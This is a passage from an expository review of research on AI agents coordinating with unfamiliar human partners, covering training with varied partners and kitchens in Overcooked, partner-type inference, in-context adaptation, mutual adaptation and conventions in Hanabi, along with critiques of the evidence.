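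A designer also has to tell Other-Play what the symmetries are, and finding them in a new game is computationally hard. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using a series of policies. The first plays at random, and each later policy learns the best response to the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but it became competitive when Cui's team trained all the policies at the same time. Researchers have also begun to give such problems to language-model agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a toy version of Hanabi with a payoff table made symmetrical, and a shortened Hanabi with one life and three hint tokens.

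### Partners of every skill

An unfamiliar cook rarely behaves like a relabelled copy of the agent. People hesitate, stand still and forget the plates. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which prepares an agent for such partners by training it with many others, some of them bad. Teams with FCP agents had the lowest scores in the interdependence study.

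Training has two stages. The researchers first train 32 agents separately by self-play, which gives them a range of conventions. They save each agent at three checkpoints: before it has learned anything, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This produces 96 partners, $\mathcal{P}$, at no extra training cost. They then train a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from this collection:

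$$\max_{\pi_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi_c, \pi_p)\right].$$

The 96 partners no longer learn during the second stage, so only the new agent adapts. If they kept learning together, they would tend to converge on the same way of playing.

In the game with two buttons, a population divided equally between A and B gives the agent no reason to prefer either, so it still matches its partner half the time. If each pair plays a second round after seeing the first, the best policy is to press whatever the partner pressed before, which always works because these partners never change. Self-play wouldn't teach an agent to watch its partner, because its copy always pressed the expected button. Training with a population therefore helps when an agent can observe some of its partner's behavior before choosing its own action, as it usually can in a kitchen.

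Training with early checkpoints as well as finished partners greatly improved FCP's results. With a human proxy, FCP pairs delivered 10.6 soups in 540 steps, compared with 4.7 when FCP had trained only with finished partners. With an untrained partner, FCP pairs delivered 8.6 soups when training included early checkpoints and 1.0 when it didn't. Also varying the design of the partners' neural networks brought no further improvement.

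The untrained partner can't have contributed much to the 8.6 soups. A third of FCP's training partners were equally useless, so the agent had a strong incentive to learn to cook alone. This may help explain why FCP left 98 per cent of people's offers unused in Counter Circuit.

Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. FCP delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred it to agents trained through self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with a model that imitates humans. It also used the two pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. People stood still much of the time, and FCP agents often encounter such behaviour in training, while self-play agents rarely do.

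The result is only limited evidence against using human data. The competing imitation model learned from half of just five recorded games per layout, so more recordings might well have improved it. The researchers also say that a more complicated game could need an unrealistically large population.

### One partner, many kitchens

FCP and the methods before it produce an agent for one kitchen. Jha and colleagues kept self-play but changed the kitchen in every game, a method they call *Cross-Environment Cooperation* (CEC). If $m$ is a kitchen drawn from a large collection $\mathcal{M}$, the objective is

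$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J(\pi, \pi; m)\right].$$

Carroll and colleagues had suggested something like this in 2019, reasoning that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating.

Jha's team use a game to illustrate why training in new kitchens can help an agent work with new partners. Two agents have to stand on different green squares, one above them and one below. Self-play agents learn rules such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fail with a partner that learned the opposite. When the squares and starting positions change every game, these rules fail even when an agent plays with a copy of itself. The agent has to learn something closer to "go to the free green square", which also works with new partners.

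On a layout it had not trained on, CEC scored 0.931 with new partners, where perfect play earns about 0.955. When the researchers added a second pair of squares that would also earn the reward, partners had more ways to disagree, and CEC's score fell to 0.404. It still scored higher than FCP (0.251) and self-play (0.083), both of which had trained on that layout.

For Overcooked, a program takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts and scatters pots, onions, plates and serving points along them, keeping the kitchen usable. It can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. The researchers kept the original five out of training, then tested CEC on them and on 100 other new kitchens, where FCP and E3T scored nothing. E3T is self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random, with an extra network that predicts the partner's next action. Agents trained in one kitchen had apparently learned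 particular sequences of moves.

In a study with 80 people, each of whom played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which, unlike CEC, had trained in those kitchens. People still rated CEC the most enjoyable and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least. Jha's team suspect that its tendency to give way lowers the score when the person has a poor plan.

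The researchers also tried combining varied kitchens with E3T's noisy partner. On the five standard layouts, the average cross-play score dropped from about 131 to 28. They thought the combination probably needed a larger network and longer training.

### Many partners in many kitchens

Zhang and colleagues later made such a combination work with *Cross-Environment Co-Play* (CECP). Its premise is that varying the kitchens doesn't get rid of conventions. They tested this in a foraging game, a version of the button game with walking added, where two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. CEC agents handled new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much as CECP agents. In Coordination Ring, CEC agents from different training runs also differed in which way they carried an onion from the bottom left corner.

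CECP turns these disagreements into training material. In the first stage, the researchers train agents separately by self-play across generated kitchens, as in CEC. They take six of these, each at an early, middle and late checkpoint, and keep two others for testing. In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners from this fixed population, again across generated kitchens. Its objective, $G$, is the average return over all these partners and kitchens:

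$$G(\pi_c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p,\, m}\left[J(\pi_c, \pi_p; m)\right].$$

With the partner and the kitchen both changing, the reward for an occasional soup gives the agent little guidance about what to notice. Zhang's team therefore add a second task. The network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, $z_t$. From these numbers and the agent's own move, $a_t^c$, it predicts the next state of the kitchen. The prediction loss is

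$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t^c)\right],$$

and training maximises $G(\pi_c) - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{pred}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count.

Suppose the partner is holding an onion beside a pot and will either drop it in or walk past. The loss at that step is 0.69 if the network gives a probability of 0.5 to what happens, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. The agent's own move is known and the kitchen follows fixed rules, so the partner's move is most of what the network has left to predict. To reduce the loss, $z_t$ has to carry information about the partner, and the agent uses the same $z_t$ to choose its actions. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

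The researchers tested CECP in the five standard layouts, which they had kept out of its training, and in 100 other new kitchens. They trained the single-kitchen methods separately on each standard layout, which should have given those methods an advantage. CECP still had the highest average return on the standard layouts, both in cross-play and with human proxies. In the 100 other kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and CECP beat CEC.

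Seventy-three people, aged 19 to 72, took part in the test. After a tutorial, each played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, with one 200-step game alongside an agent from each of six methods, in random order. The method being tested was compared with FCP, CEC, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE. MEP and CoMeDi encourage variety within the partner population, and PACE rewards an agent for identifying its partner.

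CECP had a significantly higher average return than each of the five. On five-point scales, people also rated it as adapting to them better, getting in their way less and being less frustrating than the others. CEC had also received good ratings, but it scored lower than E3T. E3T wasn't one of the five, so this test doesn't show that CECP outperforms it.

The varied kitchens and the prediction task must account for a good deal of the improvement, because it probably doesn't come from unusually varied partners. Zhang's team measured how differently the agents in each population would act in the same state. On average, CECP's partners differed slightly less than FCP's and much less than CoMeDi's.

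There is some evidence that the agent also uses what it learns about its partner during a game. In one scene from Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions and the nearer pot holds one. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot, which the partner can then fill. With an unskilled partner, it tends to finish filling the upper pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking.

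### Partners with something to avoid

A population of self-play agents varies by luck, and a partner that sometimes acts at random isn't much like a person with a different plan. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce partners that are competent but roundabout. They do this by penalising a partner for entering or coming near a chosen state, $\tilde{s}$. With one blocked state, the partner's training reward is

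$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The closer the next state is to the blocked one, the larger the penalty. If the blocked state has a cook carrying an onion through the left-hand corridor, for instance, a partner may learn to take the other corridor. It still makes soup, but by a different and perhaps slower route. The kitchen itself never changes, so this method doesn't need a program that generates new ones.

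Two policies train side by side. The partner policy $\tilde{\pi}$ receives the blocked state as an input and practises with copies of itself under the penalty. The main policy $\pi$ spends half its games with its own copy and half with $\tilde{\pi}$. It gets the ordinary reward and no information about what its partner is avoiding. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}J(\pi, \pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}J(\pi, \tilde{\pi}_{\tilde{s}})\right].$$

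Some states are a bad choice to block, because a partner that has to avoid picking up plates can't serve anything. The researchers estimate how much blocking each state would reduce expected return, $\Delta V(\tilde{s})$, and draw states with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V(\tilde{s})}$. They raise $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training, so every state is about equally likely at first, and the states that would reduce return most become rare later.

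Kang's team first tested state blocking on a task where four agents start in the centre of a small grid and have to cover four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained with plain self-play earned 990 points with copies of themselves but 77 in cross-play. In cross-play, agents trained with FCP earned 236 and those trained with state blocking earned 957.

These are the average cross-play scores in Overcooked:

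| Layout | Self-play | FCP | E3T | CEC | State blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 38 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 98 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 165 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 105 | 81 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 226 | 251 | 493 |

State blocking also uses action prediction and occasional random moves, both taken from E3T. But most of its performance comes from the blocked partners, at least in Counter Circuit, where the score fell from 168 to 38 without them. Removing practice with a copy also lowered the score, to 69.

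The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Kang's team tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states for each layout, and some of the methods it was compared with look undertrained. MEP, for example, scored only 40 points when paired with a copy of itself in Asymmetric Advantages, where ordinary self-play scored 500.

The study with people is better evidence. Forty participants each played 35 games of 60 seconds, one for every combination of seven methods and five layouts. They didn't know which method they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order. State blocking had the highest score in all five layouts and the fewest collisions per delivery. On a seven-point scale, participants also agreed most strongly, on average, that they and the AI had coordinated well as a team when they played with state blocking.

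Games with state blocking averaged 2.9 deliveries, compared with 2.6 for E3T, 1.4 for FCP and 1.2 for self-play. The lead over E3T is about one extra soup every three games. The collision measure partly depends on the score, because it divides collisions by deliveries, so a more productive pair looks smoother even if it bumps just as often. But the fluency ratings suggest that people noticed a difference.

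### Robust agents, proxies and real partners

An agent could improve in all these tests without learning much about coordination. Carroll and colleagues considered whether their imitator had helped only because its erratic behavior led the agent into more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but a later experiment by Gessler and colleagues makes it look more plausible.

Gessler's team trained ten agents by self-play, paired them with each other and saved every tenth state from those games. They then continued the self-play from these states, and repeated the process throughout training. Each agent still trained only with itself, but it practised in situations that a different partner might create. This alone raised the average cross-play score from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination.

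Training with varied partners, varied kitchens and blocked states exposes an agent to more situations, so some of the success of these methods in Overcooked probably comes from ordinary robustness. Robustness is useful, since an agent that freezes when someone leaves a plate in an odd place can't help its partner. But it is different from the ability to agree on a code or a plan, which Overcooked hardly tests.

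An agent's score with artificial partners is also an unreliable guide to how well it will work with people. In the study by Kang and colleagues, FCP averaged 224 points in cross-play over the five layouts, while E3T averaged 126 and MEP 108. With people, FCP scored lowest, with 1.4 deliveries per game compared with 2.6 for E3T and 2.1 for MEP. Scores with human proxies can be misleading too. In the interdependence study, MEP outscored COLE in Counter Circuit when each played with a proxy, but COLE did better with people.

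Even the tests with people mostly compare trained agents with one another. Carroll's team did include pairs of people, and their agent outscored them in some layouts. But the human scores came from the first 400 steps of longer games, so those players had no reason to rush a last soup before the cutoff. The studies of FCP, CEC, CECP and state blocking measure their gains against other training methods, so the results don't show whether a person would have done better with another person or alone.

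All of this evidence comes from the same small kitchens. CEC and CECP can handle layouts they have never seen, but the soup and the six actions stay the same, and the designer already knows the reward. The games with people also lasted only a minute in two of the studies and 200 steps in two others. That suits a test of first encounters, but it gives people little time to learn an agent's habits. In a longer game, they might get used to a rigid partner, which would reduce its disadvantage, or they might get tired of always being the one who steps aside.

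## Adapting to a particular partner during the work

Even an agent well trained to work with strangers eventually has to work with one particular person, whose moves soon show what kind of partner they are. Skill shows quickly, for example in whether the person fetches a plate before the soup is ready. To confirm a habit, such as always walking clockwise, the agent has to watch the person make a few soups. The person's current goal may last only seconds, so the agent has to infer it from a step or two. Willingness to follow the other partner's lead is the hardest to observe, because it shows only when their plans conflict and one of them gives way.

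### Matching a person to a type

A game is too short for an agent to learn a person's policy from scratch. In *type-based adaptation*, the designers instead prepare a library of partner types beforehand. Each type $\theta$ is a policy, $\pi_\theta$, that gives the probability of every action in every state. They also work out how the agent should play with each type, so during the game the agent only has to decide which type the person resembles.

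It does this with Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a belief $P(\theta)$ in each type. After it has observed the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ in the states $s_1, \dots, s_t$, its belief is

$$P(\theta \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_{\theta'}(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

The product is the likelihood, the probability that this type would have taken all the observed actions. The denominator makes the beliefs add up to 1.

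Suppose the library for Counter Circuit has two types: a "passer", who puts onions on the counter for the other cook, and a "carrier", who walks them around to the pot. The agent starts out considering both equally likely, then sees the person do three things while holding an onion. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Observed action | Probability for a passer | Probability for a carrier | Belief in "passer" afterwards |
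| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turns towards the counter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Steps towards the corridor | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Puts the onion on the counter | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |

The likelihood of all three actions is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144 for a passer and 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018 for a carrier. A passer is therefore eight times as likely, which gives the belief of 0.89.

The simplest rule is to play the best response to the most likely type, but this can commit the agent too early. Suppose that collecting onions from the counter earns the agent's team 80 points with a passer and nothing with a carrier, while fetching its own onions earns 60 with either. After the first action, "passer" is the more likely type, with probability 0.67, so an agent following this rule goes to the counter, even though that plan is worth only 0.67 × 80, or about 53 points, on average. An agent that weighs both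 types keeps fetching its own onions until the third action, when collecting from the counter becomes worth 71.

The agent can still confidently label a person who resembles neither type, because its beliefs always add up to 1. Because evidence accumulates, it would also be slow to notice if a person who had passed fifty onions started carrying them instead.

Ni, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*, addressed the second weakness by using only recent play. In their game, Team Space Fortress, two spaceships attack a fortress. One, the bait, flies close enough to draw the fortress's fire, which opens the shield at its back, and the other, the shooter, fires through the gap. The score is the number of fortresses destroyed per minute.

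Their library contained nine baits and seven shooters, some trained by reinforcement learning and some partly or wholly written as rules. The researchers paired every bait with every shooter and recorded the scores in a table. Five of the nine baits did best with a shooter that simply stays on the opposite side of the fortress. Shooters that stayed opposite destroyed only 1.8 to 3.1 fortresses per minute with the other two kinds of trained bait, one aggressive and one defensive, while the best learned shooters destroyed more than five.

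During a game, the agent scores each type by how well it explains the person's last $T$ actions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The agent takes the type with the highest score, looks up that type's best partner in the table and plays as that partner. In the onion example, the passer would score −0.65 and the carrier −1.34. This method picks the same type as Bayes' rule would if every type started out equally likely and only the recent actions counted. But the agent acts on the top-scoring type even when its lead is small.

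To check the matching, the researchers first had people play with fixed agents. Teams did better when the person played more like the agent's best partner in the table, with a correlation of 0.64 for people playing bait and 0.83 for shooters. Some of this correlation may reflect skill, since a person who plays like a strong trained player is probably a good player anyway.

The test of adaptation itself was a pilot with usable data from 22 human shooters and 25 human baits. Each person played with two fixed agents and three adaptive ones, which looked back over 150, 400 or 800 frames (5 to 27 seconds). The adaptive agents did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Longer windows tended to help, presumably because an agent can't learn much about a person from five seconds of flying.

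### Reading earlier games

A library limits the agent to replies prepared in advance. Retraining the agent on each new partner would remove this limit, but it needs far too much play. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found that 50 games of retraining with a new partner brought no consistent improvement, and that large updates made the agent worse.

Their alternative, the Coordination Transformer (CooT), borrows a property of language models, which can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without changing their parameters. CooT is a small sequence model that reads complete records of earlier games with its current partner, then picks moves to suit that partner.

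For training, the researchers used 36 artificial partners, many with preferences such as avoiding plates or standing still. Each had a companion agent that had learned the best response to it. One training example consists of five recorded games with a partner, $C$, a separately drawn kitchen state, $s$, and the move that the companion would make there, $\hat{a}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\hat{a} \mid s, C).$$

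Because the state doesn't continue the recording, CooT has to use the five games to infer how to play with this partner in a new situation, rather than copy what came next.

CooT starts with no records of a new partner. After each game, it adds that game to its context, keeping only the latest five. It improved over roughly the first 15 games with unfamiliar artificial partners. When the researchers suddenly swapped the partner for one with different preferences, it recovered within one to six games. In Coordination Ring, its average score rose from 34 with one remembered game to 41 with five, but fell to 36 with seven. Wang and colleagues suspect that older games mislead CooT because it was playing differently then.

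Across five layouts, CooT averaged about 69 points with artificial partners, compared with 56 for the best alternatives. On average, though, it scored only 57 per cent of what an agent trained specially for each partner could achieve.

The study with people used Coordination Ring, where CooT had not outperformed the other agents with artificial partners. Thirty-six participants each played eight consecutive 200-step rounds with each of four agents (CooT, MEP, HSP and BC). The agents came in random order, and participants could tell them apart only by colour. MEP and HSP had trained with varied populations and could carry some memory of recent play, while BC only imitated the companions' moves. After each block, participants rated the agent and wrote a comment. The researchers sorted the 144 comments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked the results by hand.

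| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best | Comments noting adaptation | Negative comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| BC | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 | 5 | 21 |

CooT was clearly the favourite, but it barely beat MEP on adaptivity, the quality it was built for. It also received slightly more negative comments than MEP, even though Gemini was instructed to ignore comments that mentioned improvement.

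Participants made many complaints about all four agents blocking their way. Some said CooT blocked them at first and then improved, while another said it never backed off. Several noticed that CooT wouldn't add onions to a pot that already had some. One said it waited with a plate beside one pot and left the other idle. Participants also complained that MEP didn't learn their way of working or never improved.

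These comments are weak evidence of what the agents learned. One participant wrote of BC, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast." BC chooses each move from the current state alone, so it can't have learned anything between rounds. The participant had probably learned to play with BC and credited BC with the improvement. Average scores over eight rounds can't show how much CooT adapted either, because it had no earlier games to read in the first round and didn't have a full set of five until the sixth.

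### Separate routines for different partners

CooT makes a new choice at every step. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) instead train the agent to switch between a few routines, called "skills". Their method, Intrinsic Action Disentanglement (IAD), has two levels. A manager with a memory tracks the game and picks one of six skills, $z$ (five in Forced Coordination), and a lower-level policy, $\pi_{lo}(a \mid s, z)$, chooses the moves for that skill. The agent also learns when to end one skill and pick another.

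If soup is the only reward, all six skills tend to collapse into the same routine, which leaves the manager nothing to choose between. IAD therefore adds a reward for keeping them apart:

$$r_{\text{IAD}} = \text{KL}\left(\pi_{lo}(\cdot \mid s, z) \,\|\, \pi_{lo}(\cdot \mid s)\right).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the probabilities of moves under the chosen skill with their average over all skills. Suppose the agent has two equally likely skills and two possible moves. If both skills go left half the time, the extra reward is 0. If one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the reward is 0.37. The weight on this reward falls from 1 to 0.05 during training, which shifts the emphasis from developing different routines to using them to make soup.

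The method separates the agent's own routines. The extra reward includes no information about the partner, so two routines could differ in ways that don't matter to any partner. The manager has to learn from the soup reward which routine suits which partner, and it practises with 16 artificial partners of varied style and ability. In a demonstration in Coordination Ring, the agent adjusted its moves to whether a person walked clockwise or anticlockwise.

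Ahmad and colleagues also recruited 30 people, of whom 24 completed both sessions, one with IAD and one with HiPT, an earlier two-level method. These were the average scores:

| Layout | HiPT | IAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 |

The paper's text reports an improvement of 22 to 47 per cent, but these averages imply 30 to 75 per cent. The averages have no measure of spread, so it's hard to tell how reliable the gains are. HiPT was also a fairly weak baseline, since FCP, which has no separate skills, outscored it in all five layouts when paired with a human proxy. The study didn't test FCP with people, so although the results support IAD over HiPT, they don't show that separate skills work better than a single good policy.

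### When the person adapts too

In all these methods, the agent tries to identify what kind of partner the person is, but the person is also trying to identify the agent. In the game with two buttons, copying the partner's last choice can fail if both partners do it. A person and an agent who start on A and B swap to B and A, then swap back, and never match. They would do better if only one of them adapted. If each instead switched at random half the time, they would match after two more rounds on average.

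In *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, a follow-up study with Team Space Fortress, Li, Ni and colleagues separated the two kinds of adaptation. They divided 134 people into three groups, each of which played 15 one-minute games. The first group played with an adaptive agent, which chose a new policy before each game based on the person's play in the last one. The second played with an agent that kept one randomly chosen policy throughout. The third played with an agent that had a new random policy in every game, so people could practice the game but had no chance to get used to a partner.

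After excluding poor data, the researchers had 42 human shooters and 29 human baits. With human shooters, the adaptive agent's teams scored 42 per cent more than teams with a constantly changing partner. Their overall lead over teams with a fixed partner was not statistically significant. The adaptive agent's teams were ahead in games 6 to 8, but people with a fixed partner caught up over the next few games. Given a few minutes, people adapted to an arbitrary partner about as well as the agent adapted to them.

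With human baits, the three groups did about equally well. The agent classed most of these people as the same type and chose the same shooter 90 per cent of the time, so it hardly adapted. Either people play bait in much the same way, or the library lacked the types needed to tell them apart.

If the person will adapt, an agent can try to lead. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, model a person who remembers only the last few steps, infers which plan the robot is following and switches to it with some probability. That probability is the person's *adaptability*, and a robot can infer it like any other type. Suppose the robot considers two kinds of people equally likely, one that switches 80 per cent of the time when the robot keeps to its own plan and one that switches 10 per cent of the time. If the person doesn't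 switch, the probability that they are the more adaptable kind drops from 50 to 18 per cent. If they don't switch the next time either, it drops to about 5 per cent.

In one example, a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm that is clearing two bottles from a table. The person wants the left bottle first, but the robot is programmed to prefer the right-hand one. The arm starts straight ahead, which commits it to neither. The robot then leads the person to the right-hand bottle if their joystick movements follow the arm, but goes to the left one if they keep pushing left.

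*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis et al., 2017) tested this approach with 51 people, comparing it with a robot that always followed the person and one that always pursued its preferred goal. Mutual adaptation led to better performance than always following the person, with similar trust. The robot that always pursued its preferred goal performed best, but people trusted it less.

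Its performance was best by definition, because the researchers had decided that the robot's goal was the right one. That makes sense if the robot knows something the person doesn't, such as which bottle is heavier. In shared writing, however, the goal may be to produce what the person prefers, in which case an agent that leads them away from that preference has failed at the task.

### Swapping roles

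Watching a person do their part of a job doesn't show what they would like their partner to do. *Cross-training*, in which team members practise each other's roles, is an established way for human teams to learn this. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted it for a person and a robot in *Human-robot cross-training*.

The training takes place in a virtual environment and alternates between two phases. In the first, both partners keep their own roles, and the robot estimates the person's policy. In the second, they swap roles, and the person demonstrates the robot's job. The robot infers from the demonstration which actions the person prefers, in effect estimating their reward function, and the person gets some experience of the robot's side of the task. The robot works out a new plan after every round.

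In experiments with 36 people, cross-training improved team performance significantly more than standard reinforcement learning did. People also trusted the robot more and thought it performed better. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, a later paper on the method, describes how to compare the robot's model of the shared plan with the person's, so researchers can check whether the two have come to expect the same things.

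Complex tasks need many rounds of cross-training, which takes time and can be tedious for people. Nikolaidis and colleagues noticed, however, that people used only a few main strategies even when a task allowed a huge number of action sequences. They grouped recordings of earlier workers into types, so that the robot only had to identify a new worker's type. Cross-training may therefore be most useful when a person will work with the same robot for a long time or has preferences that fit none of the known types.

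The evidence is also thinnest for longer partnerships. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews studies published before January 2024. It tabulates 77, although some of its percentages use a total of 82. Sixty-nine dealt with adaptation in both directions, unsurprisingly, since the reviewers were looking for such studies. Many reported better performance, decisions or trust.

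But 23 of the 77 studies didn't report how many participants they had, and the recent ones that did averaged about 32. Most took place in laboratories. The measures were often unclear too, and one study based its "accuracy" and "efficiency" on how participants felt about the interaction. Such ratings need particular caution because CooT's participants saw learning in an agent that couldn't learn. Kumar and colleagues call for studies over longer periods, which would better test whether two partners keep improving together.

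### When to hold steady

An agent that adapts can become harder to predict, as Klein and colleagues warned. A fixed routine makes most sense when the person is willing to adapt and can easily see what the agent is doing. It works poorly with someone who won't change, or when the routine leaves the person no good way to adapt, as when a cook never leaves the corridor.

The agent should also consider the points lost while the person adjusts to a change. In the onion example, collecting from the counter scores 71 points per game on average, and the agent's present routine scores 60. If the person loses one soup, worth 20 points, while working out what has changed, an agent with only one game left should keep its routine, because the expected gain from switching is only 11 points. With three games left, the expected gain is 33 points, so the agent should switch.

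An agent can limit the disruption by changing its behavior between games or after a soup is finished. It can also keep some habits fixed, such as its direction around the ring, while varying which pot it fills.

Li and colleagues suggest that their agent could instead wait until the team's progress levels off before nudging a person towards a better combination of policies. People playing bait might benefit, because most of them resembled a type that did poorly with nearly every shooter in the table. The researchers haven't tested whether people would accept the nudge.

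## Conveying intentions through hints, actions and words

An agent can learn a good deal about a person by watching, but it saves time if both partners make their intentions clear. In Hanabi, they can do this with hints. A hint that a card is green literally conveys only the card's colour. But if the players have a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, the same hint also means "play this card". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to separate what the rules guarantee from what a player may infer from the partner's choice of hint.

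Even without a convention, a player can learn something from the partner's decision to spend a token on one card and not another. Ordinary actions can also carry messages. If a player holds a card that the partner has marked as playable but does something else first, the partner can infer that the other action was more urgent. In the kitchen game, a player can leave an onion on the counter as an offer to the partner. People mix these channels freely. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) reports that players of a Portal game used gaze, movement and objects as well as speech to establish common ground.

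Inferred meanings are efficient but fragile, as Hu and colleagues show with a toy game. One player can see whether the pet behind a barrier is a cat or a dog, and the other has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the barrier. Either player can leave the game for a small, certain reward.

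Agents trained by self-play signal with the lamp. As with the two buttons, agents from separate training runs learn different meanings for it, so when paired they lose 10 points about as often as they win 10. Removing the barrier earns only 5 points, but it works with any partner who wants to guess correctly.

### The convention gap

If a pair's score drops when one player is replaced, the original players probably shared some convention, but the drop doesn't show what it was or when they used it. In *The Convention Gap* (September 2026), Fukushima and colleagues measure this more directly. Before each card that somebody plays in Hanabi, they calculate the probability that it will fail to fit on a stack, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. They then compare this prediction with what happened:

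$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of cards played, $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability of failure for card $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it didn't. The gap is usually given in percentage points. A positive gap means the players failed less often than the literal content predicts.

In the paper's worked example, a player knows from hints that one card in their hand is red or blue and has a rank of 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 across the partner's hand and the discard pile. The player drew their other cards after the hints, so the hints don't cover them.

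| Possible card | Copies still out of sight | Playable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

The card is equally likely to be any of the eight remaining copies, and five would fail, so $\hat{p} = 5/8$, or 62.5 per cent. Suppose players made 100 such plays and only 10 failed. The gap between $\hat{p}$ and the actual failure rate would then be 52.5 percentage points.

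Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair, so every order of the deck is equally likely.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal content. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets this condition.
- The player decides only from the record of the game, without help from a chat window, a meaningful pause or an earlier look at the deck.

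Under these conditions, every deal that fits the record is equally likely, so $\hat{p}$ is the true probability of failure. The player can choose safer or riskier cards, but in the long run no strategy makes them fail less often than predicted. A partner who prefers to point out playable cards breaks the second condition, because their choice of hint depends on what the cards are. In a check with simulated partners that met all three conditions, the gap over about 2.06 million plays was −0.01 points.

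### Human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs

The researchers applied the measure to two-player games played by human pairs, human-AI pairs and AI pairs. The human pairs played on hanab.live, whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so they probably used more conventions than casual players would. The human-AI games came from a 2017 study in which 228 people played with one or more of three AI partners. The AI-only games were simulated. The AI players in the human-AI and AI-only games were programs that follow fixed rules, not learned agents.

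| Player of the card | Partner | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Person | AI | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI | AI | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Human pairs didn't achieve this by choosing the cards that were safest on a literal reading. Those cards would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time on the same turns, about three times as often as the cards the players chose. The AI pairs mostly avoided risk, and 82 per cent of their plays were certain to succeed, which always gives a gap of zero.
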